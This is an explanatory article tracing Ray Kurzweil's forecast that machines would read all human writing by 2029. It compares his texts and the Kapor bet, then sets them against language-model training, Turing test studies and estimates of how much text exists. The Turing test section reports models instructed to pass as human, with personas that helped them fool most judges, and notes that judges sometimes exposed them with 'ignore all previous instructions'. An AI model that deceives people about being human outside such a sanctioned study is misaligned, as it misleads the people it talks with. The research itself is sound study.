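# Kurzweil's forecast that machines will have read all human writing by 2029

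## What Kurzweil wrote and which date he gave

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor, computer scientist and author, best known to the public for his forecasts of what artificial intelligence will do by specific dates. One of them is usually quoted as saying that by 2029 machines will have read and mastered everything humans have written. This version combines claims that Kurzweil wrote in different places between 1999 and 2005, and he gave the 2029 date for only some of them.

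Kurzweil worked on reading machines before he turned to forecasting. In 1974 he founded Kurzweil Computer Products, which developed the first software that could recognise printed characters in any normal font. Earlier scanners could handle only a few fonts. He used the software to build a machine that read print aloud to blind people, but it did not process the meaning of the words. He took up that problem much later, joining Google in January 2013 to "bring natural language understanding to Google", according to CSQ's *Ray Kurzweil*.

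Most of Kurzweil's dates for machine intelligence depend on the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden machine and hidden humans and tries to tell which is the machine. Large language models, the systems that now come closest to the forecast, did not exist when Kurzweil made it. A large language model is a neural network (software with many adjustable numbers, loosely inspired by brain cells) that developers train to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, called the training corpus. They then usually train it further to answer and act. Developers measure the corpus in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word each in English.

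Saying that a machine has read all human writing is different from saying that it has mastered it, because a machine could take in every page ever printed and still fail to answer a question about any of them. Kurzweil never defined mastery. A fair minimum is that the machine can recall what a text says and use it correctly on new problems.

### The 1999 book

Kurzweil stated the forecast plainly, with a date, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Viking, 1999). The book has a chapter each for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, written mostly in the present tense, as if reporting from that year. The chapter titled "2029" consists of short entries on topics such as hardware, disability, business, politics and the arts. Under "Education", after some remarks on how people will learn, he writes, "Computers have read all available human and machine-generated literature and multimedia material". He adds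 that this material includes written, auditory, visual and "virtual experience" works.

That covers much more than "everything humans have written", since it includes films, recordings, virtual-reality works and whatever the machines themselves have produced. Including the machines' own work is awkward, because the material keeps growing while they read it. In his next sentence, Kurzweil describes machines creating significant new knowledge with little or no human help.

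Other words in the sentence make the forecast easier to satisfy. "Available" excludes much writing, though Kurzweil doesn't say available to whom. A letter in someone's attic presumably doesn't count, but a book that survives in one unscanned copy might. "Computers" is plural, so no single machine has to have read all of it. Kurzweil probably didn't care much about this distinction, since he expected machines to share knowledge easily.

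Kurzweil uses only the verb "read", but he clearly meant more than scanning text, because the preceding sentence describes automated agents that learn on their own, without humans spoon-feeding them. Still, he doesn't claim in that entry that computers have mastered what they read. He comes closest in the imagined conversation at the end of the chapter, where a woman living in 2029 talks about George, her machine companion. George gains a kind of mastery, since the knowledge he downloads from the Web becomes part of him, but he downloads it rather than reading it, and he takes only what he wants.

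Kurzweil also states the 2029 forecast without conditions. In the same chapter he predicts that computers will pass forms of the Turing test, with some people still disputing the result, but he puts this under a different heading and doesn't make the reading forecast depend on it.

His prologue puts the events in a different order. He expects that by the 2010s computers will be able to read unaided, "understanding and modeling what they have read". "We can then have our computers read all of the world's literature", he writes, listing books, magazines, scientific journals and other available material. He gives no date there for this second step. The prologue is consistent with the later chapter if the machines finish reading by 2029, although he never lays out that timetable.

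The jacket copy, which a library catalogue record for the 1999 edition also reproduces, gives a third version of the forecast. In it, machines will exceed the memory and computing ability of the human brain by 2020, and "a mere ten years later", or about 2030, computers "will have read all the world's literature". The one-year difference from 2029 matters little, because jacket copy rounds things off. This version also omits multimedia and the word "available", leaving a short, sweeping claim that is much closer to the sentence people now repeat.

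Kurzweil offers no calculation for the reading date. In the prologue, he argues more generally that computing speed was doubling every twelve months and that machines would match the brain's capacity by around 2020. He concedes there that capacity alone won't produce flexible intelligence, and that the software matters just as much. He doesn't estimate how long machines with both would take to read the world's literature. At the end of the 2029 chapter, he jokes that this part of the book was more fun to write because it had fewer references to look up, and that he wouldn't have to worry about embarrassment for a few decades.

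### The 2002 bet

Three years later he bet on 2029 against Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs the bet. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) states the proposition in Kapor's negative form: "By 2029 no computer - or "machine intelligence" - will have passed the Turing Test." Kapor is the predictor and Kurzweil the challenger. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

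Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil wins this Long Bet if a computer passes the test before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. The rules cover judges, human competitors, interviews and voting, but do not specify how much the machine must have read.

Kurzweil made the reading claim in the essay he attached to the rules, which explained why he expected to win. He wrote of "reading and mastering all the literature and sources of information" and of "rapidly reading all human literature". The popular version presumably took its pairing of "reading" and "mastering" from this essay. Both phrases describe what a machine goes on to do once it has human-level language, and Kurzweil gave neither a date of its own.

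Kurzweil bet that a machine would reach human-level language by the end of 2029. The popular forecast is a stronger claim because it requires the machine to have then read and mastered everything by the same date. "Rapidly" suggests that he thought this further step would take little time, at least for the reading. But if the machine reaches human-level language in the autumn of 2029, as the bet allows, and needs even a few months for the rest, it won't finish until 2030.

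Kurzweil has a seat on the committee that will oversee the test. If neither he nor someone he chooses can take it, the foundation must try to appoint someone who represents his views as he set them out in the essay. The essay might therefore influence how the committee runs the test, but it doesn't change what counts as winning the wager.

### The 2005 book

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) kept his date for the Turing test but moved much of the rest to after it. The Singularity is his name for a future period of technological change so fast that it would look like a rupture in history to people with present-day minds. Chapter 1 lists the principles behind it in bullet points. On page 25, he expects computers to pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s". The next bullet begins "When they achieve this level of development", and he goes on to describe how computers will combine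 the strengths of human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, with those of machines, such as exact memory and fast sharing. Later in that description, on page 26, machines have access through the Internet to all the knowledge of the human-machine civilization and "will be able to master all of this knowledge".

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that computers would have read everything available by 2029. In this bullet, he says only that they will have access to it and be able to master it, not that they will have done so. He gives no year for this, but the bullet's place in the list suggests that machines will gain the ability when, or after, they reach the level of development marked by the Turing test.

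In the Chapter 5 section "Strong AI", his term for artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence, Kurzweil writes that moving human knowledge onto the Web will let machines "read, understand, and synthesize all human-machine information". By contrast, he writes, no human has been able to grasp all of science for hundreds of years. The book again gives no date for the machine reading, and a later essay of his repeats the phrase.

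The dates Kurzweil gives in this chapter fall after 2029. He is arguing against the idea that a machine with human-level intelligence would immediately improve itself without limit. He says passing the Turing test is comparable to matching an average educated person, and that a hundred such people from a shopping mall, asked to improve on human intelligence, wouldn't get very far. "It will take time for computers to master all of the requisite skills", he writes, and to combine those skills with the necessary knowledge bases. He expects a machine to pass the test "around 2029" and an era of consolidation to follow.

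He comes back to this with a harder test from the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, in which the machine has to pass for a leading scientist in a particular field, with another leading scientist as judge. Kurzweil expects machines to pass this test in some disciplines at around the time they pass the ordinary Turing test, and in all disciplines only later. He gives this as his reason for calling the 2030s "a period of consolidation", in which machine intelligence "incorporates the vast knowledge bases of our biological human and machine civilization". In his writing from these years, this is the closest he comes to giving a date, the 2030s, for machines mastering all human knowledge.

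Kurzweil uses "master" in more than one sense in the book, which makes the claim harder to pin down. In the same chapter he writes that "Contemporary computers can master billions of facts accurately". He is describing computers of 2005, so he can only mean that they store the facts and return them without error. A few pages later he mentions Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer as rules, and quotes its goal to "master" 100 million things by 2007. If mastery is storage, machines will have mastered human writing as soon as someone has scanned it. But he also speaks of computers mastering skills, which takes more than storage. The consolidation argument needs this stronger sense, because copying files should not take a decade.

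One passage places some of the reading before 2029. Kurzweil says that a machine will need "sufficient mastery of language and shared human knowledge to pass the Turing test", and he expects future machines to get much of their education from what people have put online. On that account, a machine would read a great deal before it passes the test and the rest afterward. He doesn't estimate how much would be left.

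### How the versions compare

| Text | Verb | Scope | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 jacket | have read | all the world's literature | none | about 2030 |
| 1999 prologue | read | the world's books, magazines, journals and other available material | computers can first read with understanding | 2010s for the skill, none for the reading |
| 1999 chapter "2029" | have read | all available literature and multimedia, human and machine-made | none | 2029 |
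| 2002 essay for the Long Bet | read and master | all literature and sources of information | human-level language | none of its own |
| 2005, chapter 1 | access, be able to master | all knowledge of the human-machine civilization | Turing-test level, by the end of the 2020s | none of its own |
| 2005, chapter 5, on machine advantages | read, understand, synthesize | all human-machine information | knowledge moves to the Web | none |
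| 2005, chapter 5, on consolidation | incorporate | civilization's knowledge bases | Turing test passed, around 2029 | the 2030s |

Only the 1999 book supports the claim that machines will have read everything by 2029, and it attaches no conditions. None of these texts supports that date for mastering everything. The popular version takes its verbs from the 2002 essay and its date from the 1999 chapter, or perhaps from the bet.

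Kurzweil and the people reporting on him repeatedly put the 2029 date alongside remarks about computers reading, so it is easy to see how the two were combined. The Japan Times' *Computers to top humans by 2029* (2014) has the year in its headline, and in the interview Kurzweil says he would like computers to "read everything on the Web and every page of every book". He is describing what he hoped to build at Google and gives no deadline in that remark. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Computers will be like humans by 2029* (2019) repeats a news report that computers will be able to "read at human levels by 2029", which concerns how well they read and leaves open how much. Someone who had seen both could easily conclude that Kurzweil predicted machines would have read all human writing by 2029.

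The publisher's summary of Kurzweil's record no longer mentions the reading claim. The author's note for *The Singularity is Nearer* credits his 1999 and 2005 books only with predicting human-level intelligence by 2029. The sentence about reading in the 1999 chapter is more specific than his claim about machines "incorporating" a civilization's knowledge in the 2030s. Someone could in principle check the 1999 claim by counting, but Kurzweil never described a test for the other.

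## Whether a machine can learn what it needs from text

The amount machines have read is a poor measure of what they have mastered unless they can learn enough from reading. Kurzweil thought that machines that already had some grasp of language could learn most of what they needed this way. Kapor's main argument against him in 2002 was that machines could not learn that much from text.

### Kurzweil's route to a machine that reads

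Kurzweil's plan starts with hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he estimated the human brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. From the result, 20 million billion calculations per second, he predicted that machines would match the brain's capacity around 2020.

The software would be modeled on the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. A machine built this way would learn basic language before it started reading human writing, which would then improve its language and widen its general knowledge.

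In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that a machine could get a basic education, which takes a person twenty years, in a few weeks or less. Only one machine would have to be taught, because it can copy what it has learned to others, whereas every child has to learn to read from scratch.

Most of the difficulty is in using brain scans to build a machine that understands basic language. Kurzweil's evidence in 2002 was that researchers already understood some brain regions in detail, but that is far less than they would need to build a machine that can follow a newspaper article.

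### Kapor's objection

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) also doubted the brain modelling. He wrote that nobody knew whether algorithms running on a copy of the brain's networks would capture what people do when they are conscious. His case against learning from books applies to any machine that gets its knowledge from scanned pages, however good its software, so it doesn't depend on this doubt.

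He argues that people learn mainly by experience, and that book learning is "a layer on top of that". They have bodies, they perceive and act on their surroundings, and their feelings shape what they are able to think. Most of what they learn this way is tacit knowledge, which they use but have never put into words. Knowledge that nobody has written down isn't in any book, so a machine that learns from books will never get it.

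Kapor could imagine such a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both relied on recalling facts. He also granted that scanning a library might produce a kind of "idiot savant". But he thought a judge would easily expose the machine by asking about physical and emotional life, because of what it "does not know and cannot know". Kapor could therefore have accepted that a machine would read everything, but he denied that it would then know what people know.

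Kapor's own essay shows a weak point in the argument. He says that people know how things look, smell and feel, and that they "can and do speak of all this" to each other. If they speak of it, they also write about it, in novels, letters and complaints on web forums. Knowledge that nobody has stated as a rule can still appear throughout what people write. Hardly anyone writes that eggs break when you drop them, but plenty of stories have broken eggs in them. Kurzweil uses the dropped egg as an example of common sense in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he says such ideas "are not clearly written down in any one place". A system that could piece them together from many places wouldn't need a single clear statement of them.

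Some skills leave hardly any trace in writing. You can't learn from a book exactly how hard to press a violin bow, for example. But the Turing test uses only text, so the judge can't check that skill either. A gap in the machine's experience affects the result only if it shows in what the machine types.

Kurzweil didn't make this argument at the time. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) agreed that most experience isn't book learning and called this Kapor's "most compelling argument". But he replied that machines wouldn't have to rely on books. They would have real or virtual bodies and learn by dealing directly with people, and they could also watch a huge amount of human interaction over the web. He added that a machine would need more than human intelligence to pass the test because, unlike a person, it has to defend an invented life story.

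The reply somewhat weakens the forecast. If machines need bodies and human company to learn what people know, reading everything won't be enough for mastery, and the popular version of the forecast leaves out much of the education Kurzweil had in mind.

### How language models learn

Language models reversed Kurzweil's order, in which language skill came before reading. Developers start with a network that has no language skill and contains no model of the brain. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns, have random values. The developers train it on text straight away, and it acquires language skill from that training.

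Suppose the training corpus contains the sentence "She dropped the egg and it broke." The training program feeds the network everything up to "it", and the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Say it gives "broke" a probability of 0.2. The program then computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

−ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61

Next, the program calculates for each parameter whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the loss, and nudges it in that direction. If the network now gives "broke" a probability of 0.6, the loss has fallen:

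−ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51

A probability of 1 would bring the loss to zero. A network guessing among five equally likely tokens would have a loss of 1.61, while a loss of 0.51 is lower than it would get by guessing between two. A single real training step changes the probability far less than this, and developers average the loss over many tokens at a time.

A model trained on text can learn that eggs are fragile even if nobody has stated it. The model predicts words better if it treats dropped eggs and dropped phones differently from dropped socks, so training adjusts its parameters to do that. Models can pick up tacit knowledge from text in this way, at least where that knowledge affects which words people choose.

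A machine can learn from text that is partly wrong. Kurzweil notes in his 2024 book that a network trained on examples of which only 60 percent are labeled correctly can still learn to give the right answer well over 90 percent of the time, because random errors cancel out. Errors that many writers share don't cancel out, though, so a model that reads everything will learn those too.

In the same book he says that networks of this kind let engineers "solve problems without understanding them". That is roughly what happened with language, so nobody had to reverse engineer the brain first. Kurzweil was more accurate on other points. He had told Kapor that future machines would rely on recognising patterns and organise themselves, unlike the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. Training a large model takes weeks or months, which isn't far from his estimate for a machine's education, and developers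 can copy the finished parameters to as many computers as they like.

Kurzweil's 2002 version had a timing problem because machines had to reach human-level language before they could do most of the reading. Language models ease this problem by doing most of their reading before anyone can hold a conversation with them.

After training a model on text, developers usually have people compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one, then adjust the model to produce more answers like those people prefer. They also give it problems that software can check, such as mathematics with known answers or programs that have to pass tests, and reinforce whatever led to success. A model can learn methods this way that no text in its corpus explained. Many developers also train models on images and sound, which contain details that a written description would leave out.

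Human feedback lets models learn from people, and practice on problems gives them a sort of experience, although neither involves a body. Together they provide a limited version of what Kurzweil promised Kapor, so when a current model does well, it isn't only because of what it has read.

### Turing tests with language models

Kapor predicted that a judge would easily expose a machine that had learned from a library. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, have since run experiments that come fairly close to testing this. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to say which was the person. If judges can't tell the two apart, they should pick the machine about half the time.

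The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants played four rounds as the judge and four as the hidden human, which gave 1,023 games for analysis. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that the judges could detect a weak machine.

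GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the judge that it was human and included some recent news and facts about the game. The other set added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

The journal article *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports these results and a new study of 205 people from Prolific, whose conversations all lasted fifteen minutes. The new study used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

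| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
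| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall, so judges chose it as the human far more often than they chose the actual human. LLaMa did less well, and its 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games, too few to distinguish that rate from an even split. But LLaMa is the better test of Kapor's argument because Meta trained it on text, without images or sound, though it also used human feedback.

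The judges' questions provide more direct evidence against Kapor. He expected a smart judge to win by probing what is most human, and in half the five-minute games the judges asked about subjects such as opinions, emotions and experiences. Questions about human experience were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that the training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on their face. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges. Verdicts were also more accurate than most when judges took a witness's ignorance as a sign that it was human, on the grounds that any AI would have known the answer. In these games, a machine was more likely to give itself away by knowing too much than through the gaps in knowledge that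 Kapor expected.

The persona results support his view more. Without the persona instructions, GPT-4.5 did not beat ELIZA by a statistically significant margin, even though it had been told it was in a Turing test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. Knowing how to seem like an ordinary person is a good example of tacit knowledge, and in these experiments the researchers had to supply some of it. An earlier result fits this pattern. According to *Who are you?* (2026), the older GPT-4 was taken for human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt Jones and Bergen found, compared with 66% for real people.

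*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) moved the game to Finland, where a model has much less local text to learn from than in English. The researchers predicted in advance that Finnish judges would identify the machine more often than chance, but the judges did not. In 36 games, their final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small, and judges who could identify the machine two times in three could have produced this result with some bad luck. Still, it gives no sign that a model lacks unwritten knowledge of Finnish culture that it would need to pass as human.

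### The test in the bet

None of this settles the Long Bet, which has a much more demanding procedure. Under the rules Kurzweil published, a committee picks three judges and three human competitors, or "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the foils by text for two hours. A single trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials.

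The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

A median rank of 2 is enough if two of the foils have medians of 2 or lower, so the machine doesn't have to come first. The rules don't specify how many of the trials it has to pass, so the committee will presumably have to decide.

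Two hours is 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's original conversations and eight times as long as their later ones. A typical conversation in the fifteen-minute study had 22 messages, so a two-hour interview at the same pace would have about 180. That gives a judge time to return to something the machine said an hour earlier and check whether its life story is still consistent. The foils may lie too, but they can always tell the truth instead.

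It is hard to say how much the extra time would help. In the fifteen-minute study, judges were no more accurate in games with more messages, but in the five-minute studies, longer games made them better at spotting LLaMa. Jones and Bergen think tests of an hour or more might be harder for the machine, and suggest trying expert judges and rewards for accuracy. Their judges were ordinary people, but the committee can appoint specialists who know how language models fail.

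Turing doesn't settle which version of his test counts. *Who are you?* points out that the five-minute figure researchers often treat as his standard comes from his prediction about machines around the year 2000 and was never part of the test's criterion.

As of December 2026 the bet is still open. The rules set the final session for 2029 and let Kurzweil or a committee member call an earlier one if they pay for it, but nobody appears to have done so. The most recent forecasts available are about a year old. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 the 525 participants put the probability at 85%. The site's central estimate for when an AI will pass a long Turing test with informed and adversarial judges was May 2029.

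Users of Manifold, where people bet play money, were less confident. In November 2025, two questions about the bet's test, listed as related to *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, stood at 52% and 55%. Some of the gap may reflect doubt that anyone will hold the test exactly as written, rather than doubt about what machines can do.

### What Kurzweil has said since 2022

Kurzweil has not used the success of language models to bring his date forward. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022 (*Ray Kurzweil: Singularity, Superintelligence, and Immortality*), he said the test should last several hours and have a judge who knows what computers can and can't do. He thought an average engineer might not be good enough. He wanted the judge to probe common-sense reasoning, which he called a key problem for language models.

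By the time he finished *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil was more impressed. According to a Coconote transcript of a talk he apparently gave in 2024, he delayed the book to cover language models, which had arrived a couple of years earlier than he expected. He said progress looked "maybe a year or two ahead of schedule", but when the interviewer asked if he was revising his date, he said he was sticking to 2029.

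In the book, Kurzweil describes GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as encouraging steps and says the rules he agreed with Kapor are much harder than other versions of the test. He also predicts that a machine will have to appear far less intelligent than it is in many areas to pass, since solving any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. The responses of Jones and Bergen's judges supported this prediction. Kurzweil enjoys pointing out that Metaculus users had moved their forecasts from the 2040s or 2050s to his date by May 2022, and at times to as early as 2026, which technically made him one of the slower forecasters.

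Kurzweil thought AI still fell short in three areas, listed in Christopher Wink's notes on the book as contextual memory, common sense and social interaction. His claim about social interaction has held up worst, since GPT-4.5 outperformed real people at small talk the following year. Common sense is close to what Kapor meant by tacit knowledge, so more than twenty years after their exchange, Kurzweil still regarded part of Kapor's objection as unresolved.

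In September 2026, Kurzweil was still keeping to a date of around 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from itmania.hu. Two months later, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that putting language and purpose inside a machine had "already been done", but he was talking about people merging with AI and didn't claim to have won the bet. He has long been wary of early claims of victory. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he found it lacking and, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

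## How much human writing language models have been trained on

"All human writing" could mean the text on public web pages, all text stored in digital form, or everything anyone has ever written, including unscanned books, manuscripts and private letters. Researchers have estimated the amount of public web text, with a wide margin of error, and made rougher guesses about private messages and email, but nobody has a credible figure for everything ever written.

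### Text on the web

The figures people usually quote come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its researchers published *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) and redid the estimates in 2024. They couldn't count web pages directly, so they estimated the size of Google's index, the set of pages its search engine can return. For each of 100 words, they compared how common it was in a large sample of web text with the number of results Google reported. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages.

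That is also their central estimate. Judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages behind most open training corpora, the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, so the researchers ran simulations that varied them and got a median of 510 trillion tokens. The 95% range is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, largely because the index might hold anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages. Their sample may also overrepresent English, which accounts for about 45% of pages in Common Crawl but only 20% of web content by another estimate. If the lower figure is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times as large as they estimated.

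Epoch's best-known estimate is of the "effective stock" of public human text, which Villalobos and colleagues put at 300 trillion tokens in their 2024 summary, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They assumed that only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on, then multiplied that amount several times over because a developer can train on the same text more than once without losing much. The effective stock therefore measures how much training the public web can support, and it counts the same sentences repeatedly. Applying the 10% to 40% to their 510 trillion tokens gives roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens of usable text.

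"Will we run out of data?" projects that developers will use the whole effective stock of public text in a single training run by about 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes the models cheaper to run, would get there sooner. A model trained on the full effective stock would have been trained several times on the higher-quality part of the public web and never on the rest, so the 2028 date doesn't support Kurzweil's forecast, though someone could easily cite it that way.

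In 2022 the same researchers had expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024, based on a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. They raised the estimate after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better for training than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text during training did little harm. Epoch's summary page still showed its figures from 2024 in May 2026.

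### Private text

Villalobos and colleagues used a different method for the whole web, including sites that search engines can't index. They estimated from user statistics that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, scaled that figure to the number of internet users in other years, and added the yearly amounts. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion. Much of this text is on platforms such as Facebook that show most posts only to people who log in.

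Their figures for private messages are rougher. Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which the researchers convert to 165 trillion tokens a year. This is probably too low, because they seem to have multiplied by the number of words per token instead of dividing. Dividing gives nearly 260 trillion.

One estimate for email is based on the assumption that a tenth of the more than 300 billion messages received each day are unique, at about 50 words each. On these assumptions, people write 625 trillion tokens of email a year, which is more than all the text on the indexed web. The one-tenth share is a guess, and neither the email estimate nor the web estimate includes documents on people's own computers.

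Developers are unlikely to train on most of this text, because doing so would seriously breach privacy and competing companies each hold part of it. Kurzweil's 1999 wording, "all available" literature, presumably excludes it.

### What developers disclose

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to a company statement quoted in the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. This seems to be the largest text corpus that any developer disclosed in 2025 or 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion for a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer.

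One disclosed figure is much larger, but it includes images and video. MiniMax, also Chinese, announced with its M3 model that it could now scale its training data to around 100 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA says M3 was trained on about that many. A single image can take up hundreds of tokens, so the total reveals little about how much text M3 was trained on. NVIDIA's model card, *minimaxai / minimax-m3*, lists the size of the text data as undisclosed.

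Training datasets have grown more slowly than Epoch projected, at least according to public figures. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch found that datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and that the largest held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, the largest would have held nearly 60 trillion by 2026.

The developers of the strongest models may well have gone further, but they don't say. OpenAI gave no corpus size for GPT-4 and Google gave none for Gemini Ultra, and neither company, nor Anthropic, appears to have published one for its leading models since. Outsiders can only infer the size from the amount of computing. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the total number of operations and D the number of tokens, the number of parameters is D/20, and so:

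C = 6 × (D/20) × D, which gives D = √(20C/6)

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which implies about 13 trillion tokens. This is only a rough guide, because a developer can train a smaller model on far more tokens with the same amount of computing.

Even developers that give a total rarely describe what is in it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models and model groups whose parameters anyone can download against 24 criteria. The documentation gave the size of the data for 37 of them, but a sufficient breakdown by language for only two and by type of source for only three. It named no independent organisation with direct access to the data, although for 14 it described the sources well enough for someone else to rebuild the corpus.

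Meta has become less specific about its training data over time. It listed seven sources for its first Llama model, including books and Wikipedia, which each made up 4.5% of the data. For Llama 3.1 it gave only broad categories, such as multilingual text (8%).

### The share one model has read

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good model for this calculation because it is recent and its developer has published how many tokens it was trained on. The table compares that number, 33 trillion, with Epoch's estimates.

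| Body of text | Tokens, central estimate | 95% range | Most that V4-Pro can have read, using the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion | 25% |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion | 6.5% |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion | 1.1% |

The result for the indexed web could be from 1.6% to 25%, depending on the index's true size. The figure for the whole web is low enough that the uncertainty hardly matters. People uploaded at least five times as much text in 2024 as V4-Pro was trained on in total.

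These percentages are upper limits because they are calculated as if every training token were a different piece of human writing from the web. Some of the 33 trillion tokens are probably repeats, because people copy text from one web page to another and removing duplicates never catches every copy. V4-Pro's corpus also includes scientific papers and technical reports, some of which may not be on the indexed web.

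Machine-written text lowers the human share further. DeepSeek-AI removed mass-produced and templated pages from its web data, partly because training on machine output can make a model worse, but it can't have found them all. Other developers add machine-written text deliberately. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model on more than 20 trillion tokens of curated and synthetic data. Although the synthetic text isn't human writing, it would count under Kurzweil's 1999 wording.

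The 33 trillion already excludes what DeepSeek filtered out of its data. The filters had to process the rejected pages, which some might call reading, but the model learned nothing from them.

### Books

People have counted books more carefully than any other kind of writing. In *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!* (Taycher, 2010), a Google engineer put the total at 129,864,880. Google gathered nearly a billion catalogue records from more than 150 libraries and other providers, then merged those that seemed to describe the same book, which left about 210 million. It removed maps, recordings, microfilm and other items that aren't printed and bound, which left 146 million, and then subtracted 16 million volumes of periodicals and government documents to reach the final total.

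Google counted editions, though people often call them titles. Every edition of *Hamlet* is a separate book in this total, and a hardcover and paperback with identical text count as two. The number of different works must be a good deal smaller.

The technology site Ars Technica called the count "probably bunk" because of errors in the catalogue data, according to *GBS* (2010), a blog post on Google's scanning project. Weinberger (2010), in *how many books*, argued that no exact count is possible because any definition of a book is arbitrary. Google doesn't appear to have published a newer total, and publishers have released sixteen more years of books since then.

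Harvard's library gives a way to turn the count into tokens. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) is a dataset of 242 billion tokens from its scanned books, just under a million volumes, so each volume has about 250,000 tokens:

130 million books × 250,000 tokens ≈ 32 trillion tokens

This estimate is probably too high. The Harvard books are mostly old, out-of-copyright library volumes, and many of the items Google counted, such as theses and children's books, are shorter. If the average book is half as long, the total is 16 trillion. Either way, every book in Google's count would fit into a corpus the size of DeepSeek-V4's. Developers can already process that much text, but a machine can't read every book because nobody has usable copies of them all.

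In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in unusual detail how the company built its book collection. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. In 2024, it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world". He and his team bought millions of printed books, many of them used, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

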